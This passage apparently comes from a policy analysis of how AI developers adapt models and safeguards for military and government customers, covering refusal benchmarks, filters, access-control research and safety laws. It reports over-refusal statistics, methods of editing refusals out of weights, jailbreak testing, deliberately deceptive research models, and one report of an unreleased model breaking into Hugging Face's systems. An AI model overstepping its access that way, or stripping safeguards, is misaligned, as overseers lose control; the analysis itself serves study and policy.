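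The published spec still contains the rule. OpenAI's scope sentence appears to cover the variant, because the variant powers an OpenAI product. OpenAI has also described the public text as "fully consistent with our intended model behavior", which it could not honestly keep saying if it intended the variant to break a root rule. It could revise the spec, or it could argue that the exception is one of the details the public version leaves out. That argument would be hard to defend if the public text contained a ban without exceptions.

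Training a bomb-disposal variant of Claude would not contradict Anthropic's constitution, because the variant would plainly be a specialised model and Anthropic has already said that some specialised models do not fit the constitution. If OpenAI trained the same kind of variant, it would contradict its own document, even though students would get the same instructions from either company's model.

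A new rule in OpenAI's current edition may help to contain a variant of this kind. Mowshowitz reports that under this rule, the model should not get around a restriction by delegating the task. An ordinary copy that is not allowed to explain how a bomb works should therefore not pass the question to the school's variant and relay the answer.

### Should a spec cover every model?

If a company can exempt a model from its spec by calling it specialised, the obvious remedy is a spec that covers every model the company trains, including research models and those only its staff use. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* called a high-minded public spec "cold comfort" if OpenAI's internal models follow a different one that serves the company's interests.

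The concern about internal models has a basis in the order of authority. When an outside business uses a model, OpenAI, the business and its users can each limit what the model does, and they want different things. When OpenAI's own staff use a model, OpenAI writes the root rules and system messages, builds the application and types the request, so every instruction comes from one organisation. The only remaining limit is that root rules must come from a published document, and that limit disappears if the internal model was trained on a different document. Internal models can also influence the public ones, because developers use models to write training examples and grade answers. A grader with different values could pass some of those values on to the public models.

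People outside the company read a spec to predict what its models will do, and the company benefits from the trust this creates. A spec that omits the deployments where mistakes would be worst will mislead these readers, even if every sentence in it is true.

However, most of a spec is irrelevant to some models. OpenAI offers approved organisations a classifier that examines images for possible child sexual abuse and returns a score. It does not hold conversations, so rules about honesty towards users or the order of authority do not apply. Yet customers reach it through OpenAI's platform, so a literal reading of the scope sentence would include it. The conflict is greater in research. Safety researchers deliberately train some models to deceive, to test whether the deception can be detected, and others to refuse nothing, to measure what the models could do if misused. A spec that bound every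 model would forbid some of this safety research.

These objections defeat the demand that all models follow identical rules. They are much less effective against the weaker demand that a company state which rules apply to each kind of model. A paragraph would be enough for the classifier. For a deliberately deceptive research model, the company could publish the exemption and its conditions, such as keeping the model off customer systems. Anthropic partly meets this demand by acknowledging in its clause that exceptions exist, and listing them would supply most of what is missing.

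Disclosure is harder for classified work. An intelligence agency may be unable to let a developer announce that the agency's variant will discuss a certain interception method, because the announcement would reveal the method. The blacked-out text about OpenAI's disputed Mission Models suggests that even an outline may stay secret. But a developer can keep a variant's permissions secret and still publish a list of what no variant may do, and OpenAI's red lines already look like such a list.

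It is unclear whether the red lines in OpenAI's model spec govern its classified Pentagon work. The red lines rule out mass surveillance anywhere, while the limit OpenAI announced for the Pentagon work covers only mass *domestic* surveillance. If an analyst on a classified network used the model to search the phone records of an entire foreign city, that would cross the spec's red line but comply with the announced limit. OpenAI could explain publicly which of the two governs without disclosing anything about an operation.

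## What refusal training and outside filters do when the policy changes

When a company loosens its usage policy without changing the model, the model may still refuse requests that the new policy permits. Two groups of researchers have measured how often models refuse military questions, and they got very different results.

### Questions written by veterans

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put 221 questions to 31 public models and three military ones. US Army veterans wrote the questions without help from AI, and the main author had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. They looked for questions that service members often ask but that an AI model might treat as unsafe. Another model helped to sort the replies into answers, refusals and deflections, which change the subject or are too general to be useful.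 The researchers counted blank replies separately because these probably came from outside filters rather than the model.

The table gives some of the results, as percentages of the veterans' questions.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1 | 41.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
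| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 60.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6 | 83.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0 | 96.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B, edited to refuse less | 69.5 | 29.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

If a public-sector subsidiary had sold GPT 5.2 unchanged, under a usage policy that permitted all 221 questions, its customers would have got an answer about once in 24 attempts. Under the same policy, customers of Claude 4.5 Sonnet would have got answers eleven times as often. These figures don't show what a government customer gets today, because the researchers reached the models through ordinary commercial services, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

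The blank replies give a rough idea of how much a company could gain by lifting its filters alone. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 12.8% of replies were blank. If the model had answered every question that a filter stopped, its answer rate would have risen only to 59.4%. GPT 5.2 returned no blank replies, so its refusals came from the weights and lifting filters would not have raised its answer rate, unless some of those refusals were polite messages written by a filter.

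Refusal rates also changed for reasons unrelated to anyone's policy. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the questions with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and 16.6% with it on, perhaps because reasoning gives a model more chance to recall a rule against answering. Wording also affected refusal rates. When the researchers had AI models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, GPT 5.2 answered 15.9% of them and DeepSeek R1 answered 86.7%.

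For a company planning a government variant, the most useful comparison is between gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, and EdgeRunner 20B, a version of it trained further on military material. EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7% of the questions and gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0%, a difference of less than one question out of 221. Teaching a model more about a subject evidently need not make it more willing to discuss it.

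Developers can also train or edit refusals away. When EdgeRunner 20B's makers did this, its answer rate rose from 3.0% to 69.5%, but it still refused more than a quarter of the questions. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can try this, including a licensee or a subsidiary with its own servers.

These figures come from an interested party. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models, and they argue that such models should refuse nothing. They also chose questions that were likely to be refused, so GPT 5.2's 95.2% doesn't measure how often it would refuse a soldier's everyday questions, many of which are presumably routine. Of their three question sets, they released only one, which an AI model wrote, so outsiders can't judge how many of the veterans' questions a cautious human adviser would also have declined.

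### A military test with almost no refusals

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions based on US military texts about the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. Only six models refused any questions. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most, at nine questions, or 1.7%.

The two tests ask for very different things. In a typical ARMOR question, a military unit expects an attack on a valuable target to kill 15 civilians, and the model must choose which of three statements gives the legal constraint. The correct answer in this case is the one that limits the attack. The researchers also screened the questions by hand to keep out violence, so that refusals would not merely reflect a filter's reaction to a violent word. The veterans instead selected questions likely to draw refusals. Together, the tests show that most models will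 discuss the rules of war but many will not help fight one.

GPT-5 Mini refused none of ARMOR's questions but 94.7% of the veterans'. The ranking of models can also change between tests. DeepSeek R1 answered more of the veterans' questions than any other public model, but its seven refusals on ARMOR were the second-highest total. Those seven may not all be real refusals, because Johns and colleagues counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, which would include rambling without choosing a letter.

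Some of the few refusals in ARMOR look like mistakes. Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B refused questions about when troops may fire, and ARMOR suggests that words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" may have triggered the refusals. No sensible usage policy would forbid such lawful questions, so a developer could remove these refusals without loosening any rule.

A vendor could honestly advertise the same model as refusing 0% or 95% of military questions, depending on the test. To find out whether a model suits a usage policy, a customer needs to test it with questions about the uses that policy permits. For example, an army's legal office and its bomb-disposal school would need different questions.

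### Changing the filters and leaving the model alone

A company can most quickly give two groups of customers different behaviour by giving them different outside safeguards. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, including any refusals learned in training, but have different classifiers.

Fable's classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads to answer it, such as files, search results and stored memories. A document that the user has never opened can therefore trigger a block. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, an older model from the company's Opus series then answers the request in the same conversation, which is called a fallback. The user sees a notice about the switch, and the conversation stays with Opus until the user changes back. Users can turn fallback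 off, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. Businesses that connect their own software to Fable get no fallback unless they set one up, so their customers may get no answer where a Claude subscriber would get one.

At launch, every fallback went to Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which describes the version released in November 2026, in most applications flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, while biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. The launch figure of fewer than 5% of sessions predates several changes to the classifiers and may no longer hold. It was also an average over all users, so the rate could be much higher in some fields. Anthropic advised professional biologists not to rely on Fable 5 or 5.1 for their research because so many of their requests would fall back.

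Anthropic can also lift one filter and keep another, so each combination works like a separate policy. For example, it planned a programme for biomedical researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

Filters can also change within days, as happened several times that June. Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised its safeguard against using Fable for frontier AI development so that it sent flagged requests to an Opus model. The next day, the US government placed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and service resumed the next day. Poireault (2026),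 in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable returned with a new classifier. In over 99% of cases, the classifier blocked the jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) that had prompted the controls.

The suspension shows that an outside control can be fast but too broad. The government's rule depended on nationality, which Anthropic's systems did not record, so the company had to treat an engineer in Ohio the same as one in Shanghai. A public-sector subsidiary that sells only to vetted agencies knows much more about its users. That is a practical advantage of a separate company, though a separate sales programme with the same identity checks would offer the same advantage.

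An updated filter may not reach all sellers of a model at the same time. In August 2026 Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier to reduce false alarms. It released the new version on its own services first, with those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. The 30-day storage rule also now varies between customers. Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5.2 without storage while it prepares monitoring that runs on data held in the customer's own systems.

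The drawback of this approach is that the shared weights must be permissive enough for the most trusted customer. The model behind Fable can do anything a cyberdefender can get Mythos to do, and only the classifiers keep the general public from using it that way. The classifiers seem strong. Anthropic reported that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that would work across many requests, and found none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial, and Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks.

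Filters also don't help a company with the opposite problem. They work by blocking behaviour for some customers, so they can't restore behaviour that training has removed for all of them. A company whose model refuses 95% of what a new policy permits has to change the model or its instructions.

### Putting the policy in the prompt

Changing a model's instructions takes less work than retraining it, if the model follows them. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a model to obey whatever written safety policy, or "safety configuration", appears at the start of a conversation. In one example, a video-game studio allows graphic fights and dead bodies but no severed limbs. The provider trains the model once and can then serve customers with different needs by changing the written policy.

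To train such a model, the researchers generated many short policies from eight categories of risk. They paired each risky request with some policies that allowed it and others that did not. They then collected replies and penalized them slightly for risky content that the policy allowed, more for failing to answer, and most for forbidden content. They trained the model on about 122,000 pairs of better and worse replies to answer risky requests that the policy allowed and refuse the rest.

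The researchers rated each reply's helpfulness from 0 to 1 and made the rating negative if the reply broke the policy. A refusal scored 0. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, averaged 0.408 after the training. The best result from prompting alone, with the policy and five worked examples, was 0.217.

Most of the gain came from fewer needless refusals. Helpful replies that obeyed the policy rose from 28.6% to 52.0%, while helpful replies that broke it rose from 1.8% to 5.2%. For policies on weapons, drugs or sexual content, which the researchers had left out of the training, the score was 0.293 and 8.0% of replies were helpful but broke the policy. That rate would be acceptable for a games studio but not for a company that had promised never to assist with a weapon.

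Zhang and colleagues wanted customers' rules to be checked, because the adjustable model would follow a bad policy as readily as a good one. In their scheme, an authorised person at the customer drafts the configuration, the provider reviews and amends it, and ordinary users receive a service with the approved text built in, without direct access to the adjustable model. If a parent company applied this to a subsidiary, the important decision would be who reviews the configurations, because a subsidiary that reviews its own could permit anything the adjustable model is able to do.

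The study is two years old, and its main results come from a model that was small even then. Current models follow long instructions far better, so prompting alone may now come closer to the trained result. One finding still matters for developers, like OpenAI, that rank instructions by authority. A model can learn to give some instructions priority over others and still be poor at carrying out a detailed policy. The researchers believed GPT-4o mini had already learned to prioritize instructions this way, but putting a policy in its prompt did not improve its score.

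### A separate model for one class of customer

A company can also train a variant of its model. In 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers, some of whom were already using them. FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers* reports that the company described the models as "custom-built" and said they could handle classified material, performed better in languages important to national security and had a greater understanding of intelligence and defence work.

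Most of these improvements concern what the models know. Only the point about classified material suggests that they might also refuse less, since a model trained for the public has good reason to be wary of documents marked secret. FedScoop's report gives no refusal rate. After the EdgeRunner result, one shouldn't assume that a model with a better grasp of defence will be more forthcoming about it. Claude Gov might answer most of the veterans' questions or hardly any. (The disputed Pentagon document that asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" at least named the property that matters here.)

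A variant is the most thorough way to match a model to a second policy, but the least convenient to maintain. The developer has to train, test and host it, and repeat much of this whenever a better base model comes out. If a policy tightens, a company can switch a filter back on in an afternoon, but a variant's permissions are trained into its weights, so the company has to retrain it, withdraw it or put new filters around it. If the variant runs in a classified data centre, the company may need the customer's cooperation to do any of these things.

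### Several levels of access in one set of weights

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) regard separately trained models as the gold standard for giving different users different abilities, but too expensive for the largest systems. They and two other groups published cheaper alternatives in 2026. All three control a model's abilities, whereas refusal training affects which requests it will carry out. A customer without access to virology would get a model with little knowledge of the subject, instead of one that has extensive knowledge but is trained not to share it.

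Roland and colleagues added small modules to a model, one for each sensitive subject. During training, text about virology always updated the virology module but only sometimes updated the rest of the model, so most of the specialised knowledge collected in the module. For a customer who isn't entitled to that knowledge, the operator leaves the module out. The researchers tested this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, using models of up to 5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Leaving a module out worked about as well as never having trained on the subject, and the method took one training run instead of five.

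However, a model keeps some ability in a subject when the module for it is left out. In an experiment with children's stories, topics such as alien encounters stood in for dangerous subjects. With one topic's module left out, the model performed as well on that topic as an ordinary model that had done 61% of its training. A model that had never seen any stories on the topic did slightly better, at 65%. General knowledge of how stories work evidently carries over, and the same is presumably true of general biology. The researchers also expect that an attacker with enough data could partly restore a missing subject by further training.

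El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, instead put the extra abilities behind a secret key. The key is a list of instructions for rearranging about 5% of the model's parameters. Without it, the model works like an ordinary public one. Applying the key unlocks abilities that the developer taught the model only in its rearranged form. With the key, a 650-million-parameter model learned Spanish and, in a separate experiment, learned to follow instructions, while the public form learned neither. A smaller model recalled all 400 invented biographies with the key and none without it. When the researchers posed as attackers and trained the public form on half of the biographies, they recovered nothing from the other half, and knowing 85% of the key was almost useless.

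This design would suit a corporate group, because the parent could give identical weights to its consumer company and its public-sector company, and the key only to the second. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the key would be a file of about 266 kilobytes. A file that small is easy to steal, and a stolen key would work on every copy of those weights already in circulation. The parent could replace the key only by issuing new weights. A developer also can't add a key to a finished model, because the training has to allow for the rearrangement from the start, which takes about 5% more computation. El Feghali and colleagues tested harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities and offer no proof of security. They also found that the secret training leaves statistical traces, which partly reveal which parameters the key moves.

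In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) reduce a model's abilities for each user, whereas those researchers unlock them. They worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model, and gave it 84 internal controls with ten settings each. They then used a computer search to look for combinations of settings that lowered the model's scores on hazardous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and left its other knowledge intact.

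A company with several policies may need to combine restrictions, for instance for a customer barred from both biology and chemistry. On average, adding a second restriction made the first slightly more effective. But two sets of restrictions that did no damage separately could harm the model's general knowledge and fluency when applied together, and the researchers proved that this harm has no general upper limit.

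Some of the restrictions also failed outright. Vanagas and colleagues had set aside half of their test questions, and on those the model lost at most half as much hazardous knowledge as it had in the search. On the cybersecurity questions, the loss disappeared. No setting weakened the model's hacking knowledge without degrading its prose beyond the limit the researchers had set in advance. This is a serious gap because cybersecurity is one of the subjects in which companies most want to treat customers differently. The method also works only if users can send requests but have no access to the weights. A parent company that hosts the model for its subsidiaries could therefore use it, but a licensee with its own copy could undo it.

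All three studies used models far smaller than those governments buy, and they cover only some of the uses that policies forbid. Withholding a subject from a model makes sense when the danger lies in rare knowledge, such as how to alter a virus. It does little to prevent mass surveillance, which mostly takes ordinary skills, such as reading and summarising messages, that no developer could remove and still have a product to sell.

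### What else changes when refusals fall

FitzGerald and colleagues report that making EdgeRunner 20B more forthcoming raised its answer rate by 66.5 percentage points and lowered its scores on other military tasks by an average of only 2%. Those scores measure skill, not whether the edited model also began to answer questions that no army would permit. The veterans' questions don't test for this either, because the veterans considered all of them legitimate, so a model that refused nothing would get a perfect mark on them.

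The test that Zhang and colleagues built for their safety configurations can detect this problem, since it includes requests that the written policy forbids. They tried it on a version of GPT-4o from which they had removed most refusals. The removal hardly changed the model's general ability, with its score on a standard test of conversation falling from 9.03 to 8.98 out of 10. But when the researchers gave both versions the same written rules, 24.1% of the altered model's replies were helpful but forbidden, compared with 0.8% for the ordinary GPT-4o. Among helpful replies alone, nearly a third of the altered model's broke the rules, compared with about one in 40 of the ordinary model's.

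The altered model gave more of the permitted answers than the model it replaced, 51.9% against 32.8%, and its conversation score was unchanged. But it did worse on the combined measure, which subtracts the violations, so a customer who looked only at the first two results would have mistaken it for a clear improvement. Removing refusals had made the model less responsive to any policy, rather than moving it from a strict policy to a looser one.

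This matters to a subsidiary because its looser policy would still prohibit some uses. When Anthropic relaxed its policy for selected agencies in 2024, it kept its bans on weapons design and disinformation. A variant with its refusals removed would not follow such bans on its own, so the company would have to enforce them with filters and logs. The company could instead train the variant on the new policy, with examples of what to refuse and what to answer. FitzGerald and colleagues also want military models to have deeper training and not just an edit, but they aim to eliminate refusals entirely, which would leave the people and systems around the model to enforce every remaining limit.

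Evidence on the side effects of retraining is thin and mixed. Military training left EdgeRunner 20B's refusals almost unchanged, but removing GPT-4o's refusals disrupted its ability to tell permitted requests from forbidden ones. A company can't predict the effects of its own retraining from one such result, but it can test each variant on requests that its new policy permits and requests that it forbids, and compare the results with those of the original model.

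Side effects can appear even when nobody is trying to reduce refusals, and the fix may not be included in the model's weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that some responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions in its Claude app, and planned to address the cause when training later models.

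## Whom a safety commitment binds

Tarn, an invented AI company in San Francisco, used 500 trillion trillion computing operations to train a model that it sells to the public. Its wholly owned subsidiary, Tarn Federal, retrains a copy of the weights to refuse fewer questions about explosives and hacking, and sells this variant to government agencies. The retraining uses one trillion trillion operations, 0.2% of the original amount. Tarn has promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, guard them against misuse, forbid certain uses and publish what it finds. Whether the variant breaks any of these promises depends on who made them and what they cover.

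Tarn's tests of what the model can do remain informative about the copy, since light retraining is unlikely to add much dangerous knowledge. But safeguards such as filters and identity checks don't come with the weights, so someone has to set them up again. Tarn Federal also has to write any ban on certain uses into its own contracts. Tarn might technically keep its promise to publish by reporting only on the commercial model.

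It also matters whom Tarn made the promise to. A pledge to a government, a company's own safety policy, a statutory duty and an agreement with a state attorney general can contain nearly the same words, but only the last two give anyone an obvious way to enforce them.

### Pledges to the White House and at Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the companies as "Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, and OpenAI". Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. These are trade names, and the pledges mention no subsidiaries. Google Public Sector, for example, had existed for a year by July 2023. An ordinary reader would assume that "Google" included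 it, but its lawyers could answer that it had signed nothing. Nobody has had to settle the point, because the pledges carry no penalties and the White House set up no way to monitor them.

The pledges also cover only models more powerful than a given benchmark. The July version applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". In September the White House changed the benchmark to the most advanced model of the company making the commitment. Tarn Federal's variant refuses fewer requests than Tarn's model but is no more powerful, so the pledges would not cover it even if Tarn Federal had signed them itself.

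The companies also promised to protect unreleased weights and limit access to the staff who need it, which matters when a parent copies weights to another entity's servers. Wang and colleagues gave the 16 companies an average score of 17% on this promise, compared with 53% for the pledges as a whole, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores are based only on what the companies had published by the end of 2024, so some may have had good security they didn't disclose, but outsiders had almost nothing to check it with.

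In May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The text calls them "organisations" and, like the White House pledges, doesn't mention subsidiaries. But its definition of frontier AI includes any general-purpose model that matches the most advanced ones, so a more permissive copy of a frontier model qualifies. The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. The variant is covered if "Tarn" means the whole group, but Tarn Federal made no promise if the name means only the company that signed.

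Licensees are a simpler case, because a commitment binds them only if they signed it, whatever the developer promised. Microsoft signed both sets of commitments itself, so its own pledges applied when it sold OpenAI's models.

### What the companies' own frameworks cover

Many large developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out how they test models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards those abilities require. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a danger threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards addresses the risk. One example it gives is a significant change in the conditions under which OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it. The scope section has no exemption for governments. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, decides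 whether the framework applies.

If Tarn had adopted this framework, it probably wouldn't have to repeat its capability tests on the variant. OpenAI runs such tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it, so the results would already describe something like Tarn Federal's variant. The case for the safeguards would be weaker, because one argument the framework allows is that a model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to get around its refusals, and Tarn Federal has trained some of those refusals away.

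Tarn could fill the gap with another permitted argument, trust-based access, which holds that the people who get the model won't use it to cause the harm in question. A vetted army school would then be part of the safeguard. This is reasonable, but it doesn't protect against someone using a stolen password. The framework also covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A targeting error that killed a hundred people would be far below this level, so the framework would not settle most disputes about military use.

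A footnote partly exempts versions fine-tuned from a model that has not reached OpenAI's "High" threshold. They ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to think they have become much more capable. A subsidiary could therefore retrain such a model to refuse less without having to add safety measures. The exemption matters less than it did in 2025 because OpenAI's newest models are well past that threshold in cybersecurity.

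In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A month later, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, pointed out that the 2025 text did not reflect the split between OpenAI's nonprofit and its main for-profit company. Because the text treats OpenAI as a single body, it offers little guidance on the company's subsidiaries.

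A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, does name legal entities. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. It names OpenAI OpCo, LLC as responsible for covered models in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited as responsible for those in the European Union. It doesn't mention OpenAI Public Sector, LLC. The most natural reading is that OpCo is responsible for every covered model in the United States, whichever OpenAI company sells it. But OpenAI doesn't explain how OpCo would make the public-sector company comply.

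OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as the foundation for its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain calls the newer one "watered-down" and lists what it lacks, notably the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. Only the newer framework exposes OpenAI to penalties under California's statute. A regulator would therefore find OpenAI's stricter promises harder to enforce, for its commercial models as much as for any government variant.

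Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary. The version effective from July promises published reports on the risks of "our models", which would ordinarily include Claude Gov, since Anthropic trains it and offers it without a separate subsidiary. The policy's protections against chemical and biological weapons include access controls that let trusted users bypass Anthropic's classifiers. Giving a vetted agency fewer filters could therefore be an application of the policy.

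Since February 2026 the policy has also committed Anthropic to less. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". But it also says in the policy that it expects its threshold for AI systems able to commit sabotage may eventually apply to systems deployed within governments.

Google DeepMind and xAI chose different kinds of threshold in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind's thresholds depended on a model's capabilities, so removing refusals would not by itself move a model across one. xAI's framework included a limit on behavior, under which its model should answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted requests. A subsidiary that retrained Grok to refuse less could exceed that limit without making Grok more capable. xAI's framework also allowed it to reserve the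 full functions of its models for trusted parties, including government agencies.

### California and New York count an affiliate's money

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines affiliates in the usual way, including control through intermediaries. The law's rules on safety frameworks and reports, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), use this definition only to count revenue. A developer is "large", and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous year. A rich group therefore can't escape those duties by training its models in a subsidiary with no income, but a company doesn't take on duties just by being an affiliate.

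The duties fall on a "frontier developer", meaning a person that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 100 trillion trillion operations. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it.

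Tarn is clearly a large frontier developer, but Tarn Federal is harder to classify. California's law counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning together with that of the original training run, so Tarn Federal's variant is a frontier model. But whether a company is a frontier developer depends on how much computing power the company itself used, and Tarn Federal used a hundredth of the threshold. The better reading seems to be that Tarn Federal is not a frontier developer and has no obligations under the law.

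Tarn might still have to publish a report on the variant. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a "third party", but its definitions don't explain that term. If Tarn Federal counts as a third party, Tarn deployed only the original model, for which it already has a report, and the variant came from a company with no duty to report. If Tarn Federal is instead an arm of Tarn, selling the variant to an agency is Tarn's own deployment and requires a new report. The group therefore benefits from greater separation between its companies. The argument that they are separate would be weak, however, if Tarn's own engineers had done the retraining, because Tarn would then have trained the variant itself.

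Even a report on the variant might not reveal much about permitted uses. SB 53 requires the developer to list "generally applicable" restrictions, so the developer could omit a clause negotiated with one agency. Developers may also redact material to protect national security. They must describe and justify the redaction as far as national security allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

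The law excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't exempt government models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert help with a biological weapon. The law therefore doesn't cover risks from the army's lawful use of Tarn Federal's variant, but it does cover the risk that a thief will copy the variant from Tarn Federal's servers and get its help with a nerve agent.

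Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's version, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendments brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports the same computing threshold and the same $500 million test, again counting affiliates' revenue. Tarn Federal therefore escapes in much the same way. It may also escape because the act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A variant that runs in a Virginia data centre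 for users at the Pentagon might not meet that condition.

New York could close the gap more easily than California. Its Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might be able to use these powers to clarify how the act treats a company that retrains an affiliate's model. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definition of a frontier developer every year, but can only recommend that the legislature change it.

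### The European test for a company that modifies a model

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A corporate group can therefore have some choice about which of its companies is the provider. OpenAI names its Irish company as the provider, and that company's directors oversee the most serious risks for European purposes.

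The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 include a rough test for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes a provider in its own right if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For Tarn's model, a third would be about 167 trillion trillion operations. Tarn Federal used one trillion trillion, so it could repeat its retraining a hundred times and still not be a provider under this test.

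The computing power used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the change reduces its refusals. Edits like the one that made EdgeRunner AI's military model refuse far less often generally need only a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training. The Commission's test is therefore better at identifying who has built a substantially new model than who has made an existing one more dangerous.

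But the guidelines may still cover the variant through Tarn's own duties. They count further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. If Tarn Federal retrained the model because Tarn asked it to, Tarn's duties to assess and reduce serious risks would extend to the retrained model. It is often easy to argue that a wholly owned subsidiary acted on its parent's behalf. That would be much harder to argue for a licensee with its own customers and its own reasons for wanting fewer refusals. European law therefore seems to reach Tarn Federal's work more readily than Californian law does, provided that the group sells the model in Europe.

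The act doesn't apply to AI systems that someone markets or uses exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whatever kind of organisation is involved. If Tarn Federal supplies the variant only to a defence ministry, the act doesn't cover that system, but if it also supplies a police force investigating burglaries, it can't rely on the exclusion for the police version. A military sale also doesn't release Tarn from its duties for the general-purpose model it sells to everyone else.

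### When a parent pays for what its subsidiary did

These rules don't determine who pays if the variant helps someone cause harm. Limited liability normally protects Tarn from claims against Tarn Federal. American courts rarely "pierce the corporate veil" and make a parent company pay, and when they do, it is usually because the parent has abused the separation, for instance to commit fraud.

A parent can also be liable for its own acts, which doesn't require piercing the corporate veil. In the leading case, *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a subsidiary of CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, had owned a badly polluted chemical plant in Michigan. The federal government wanted the parent to share the clean-up cost under a statute that makes the "operator" of a polluted site liable. The US Supreme Court held that the parent would be liable as an operator only if it had itself managed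 or directed the plant's pollution-related operations, and that owning or even controlling the subsidiary was not enough.

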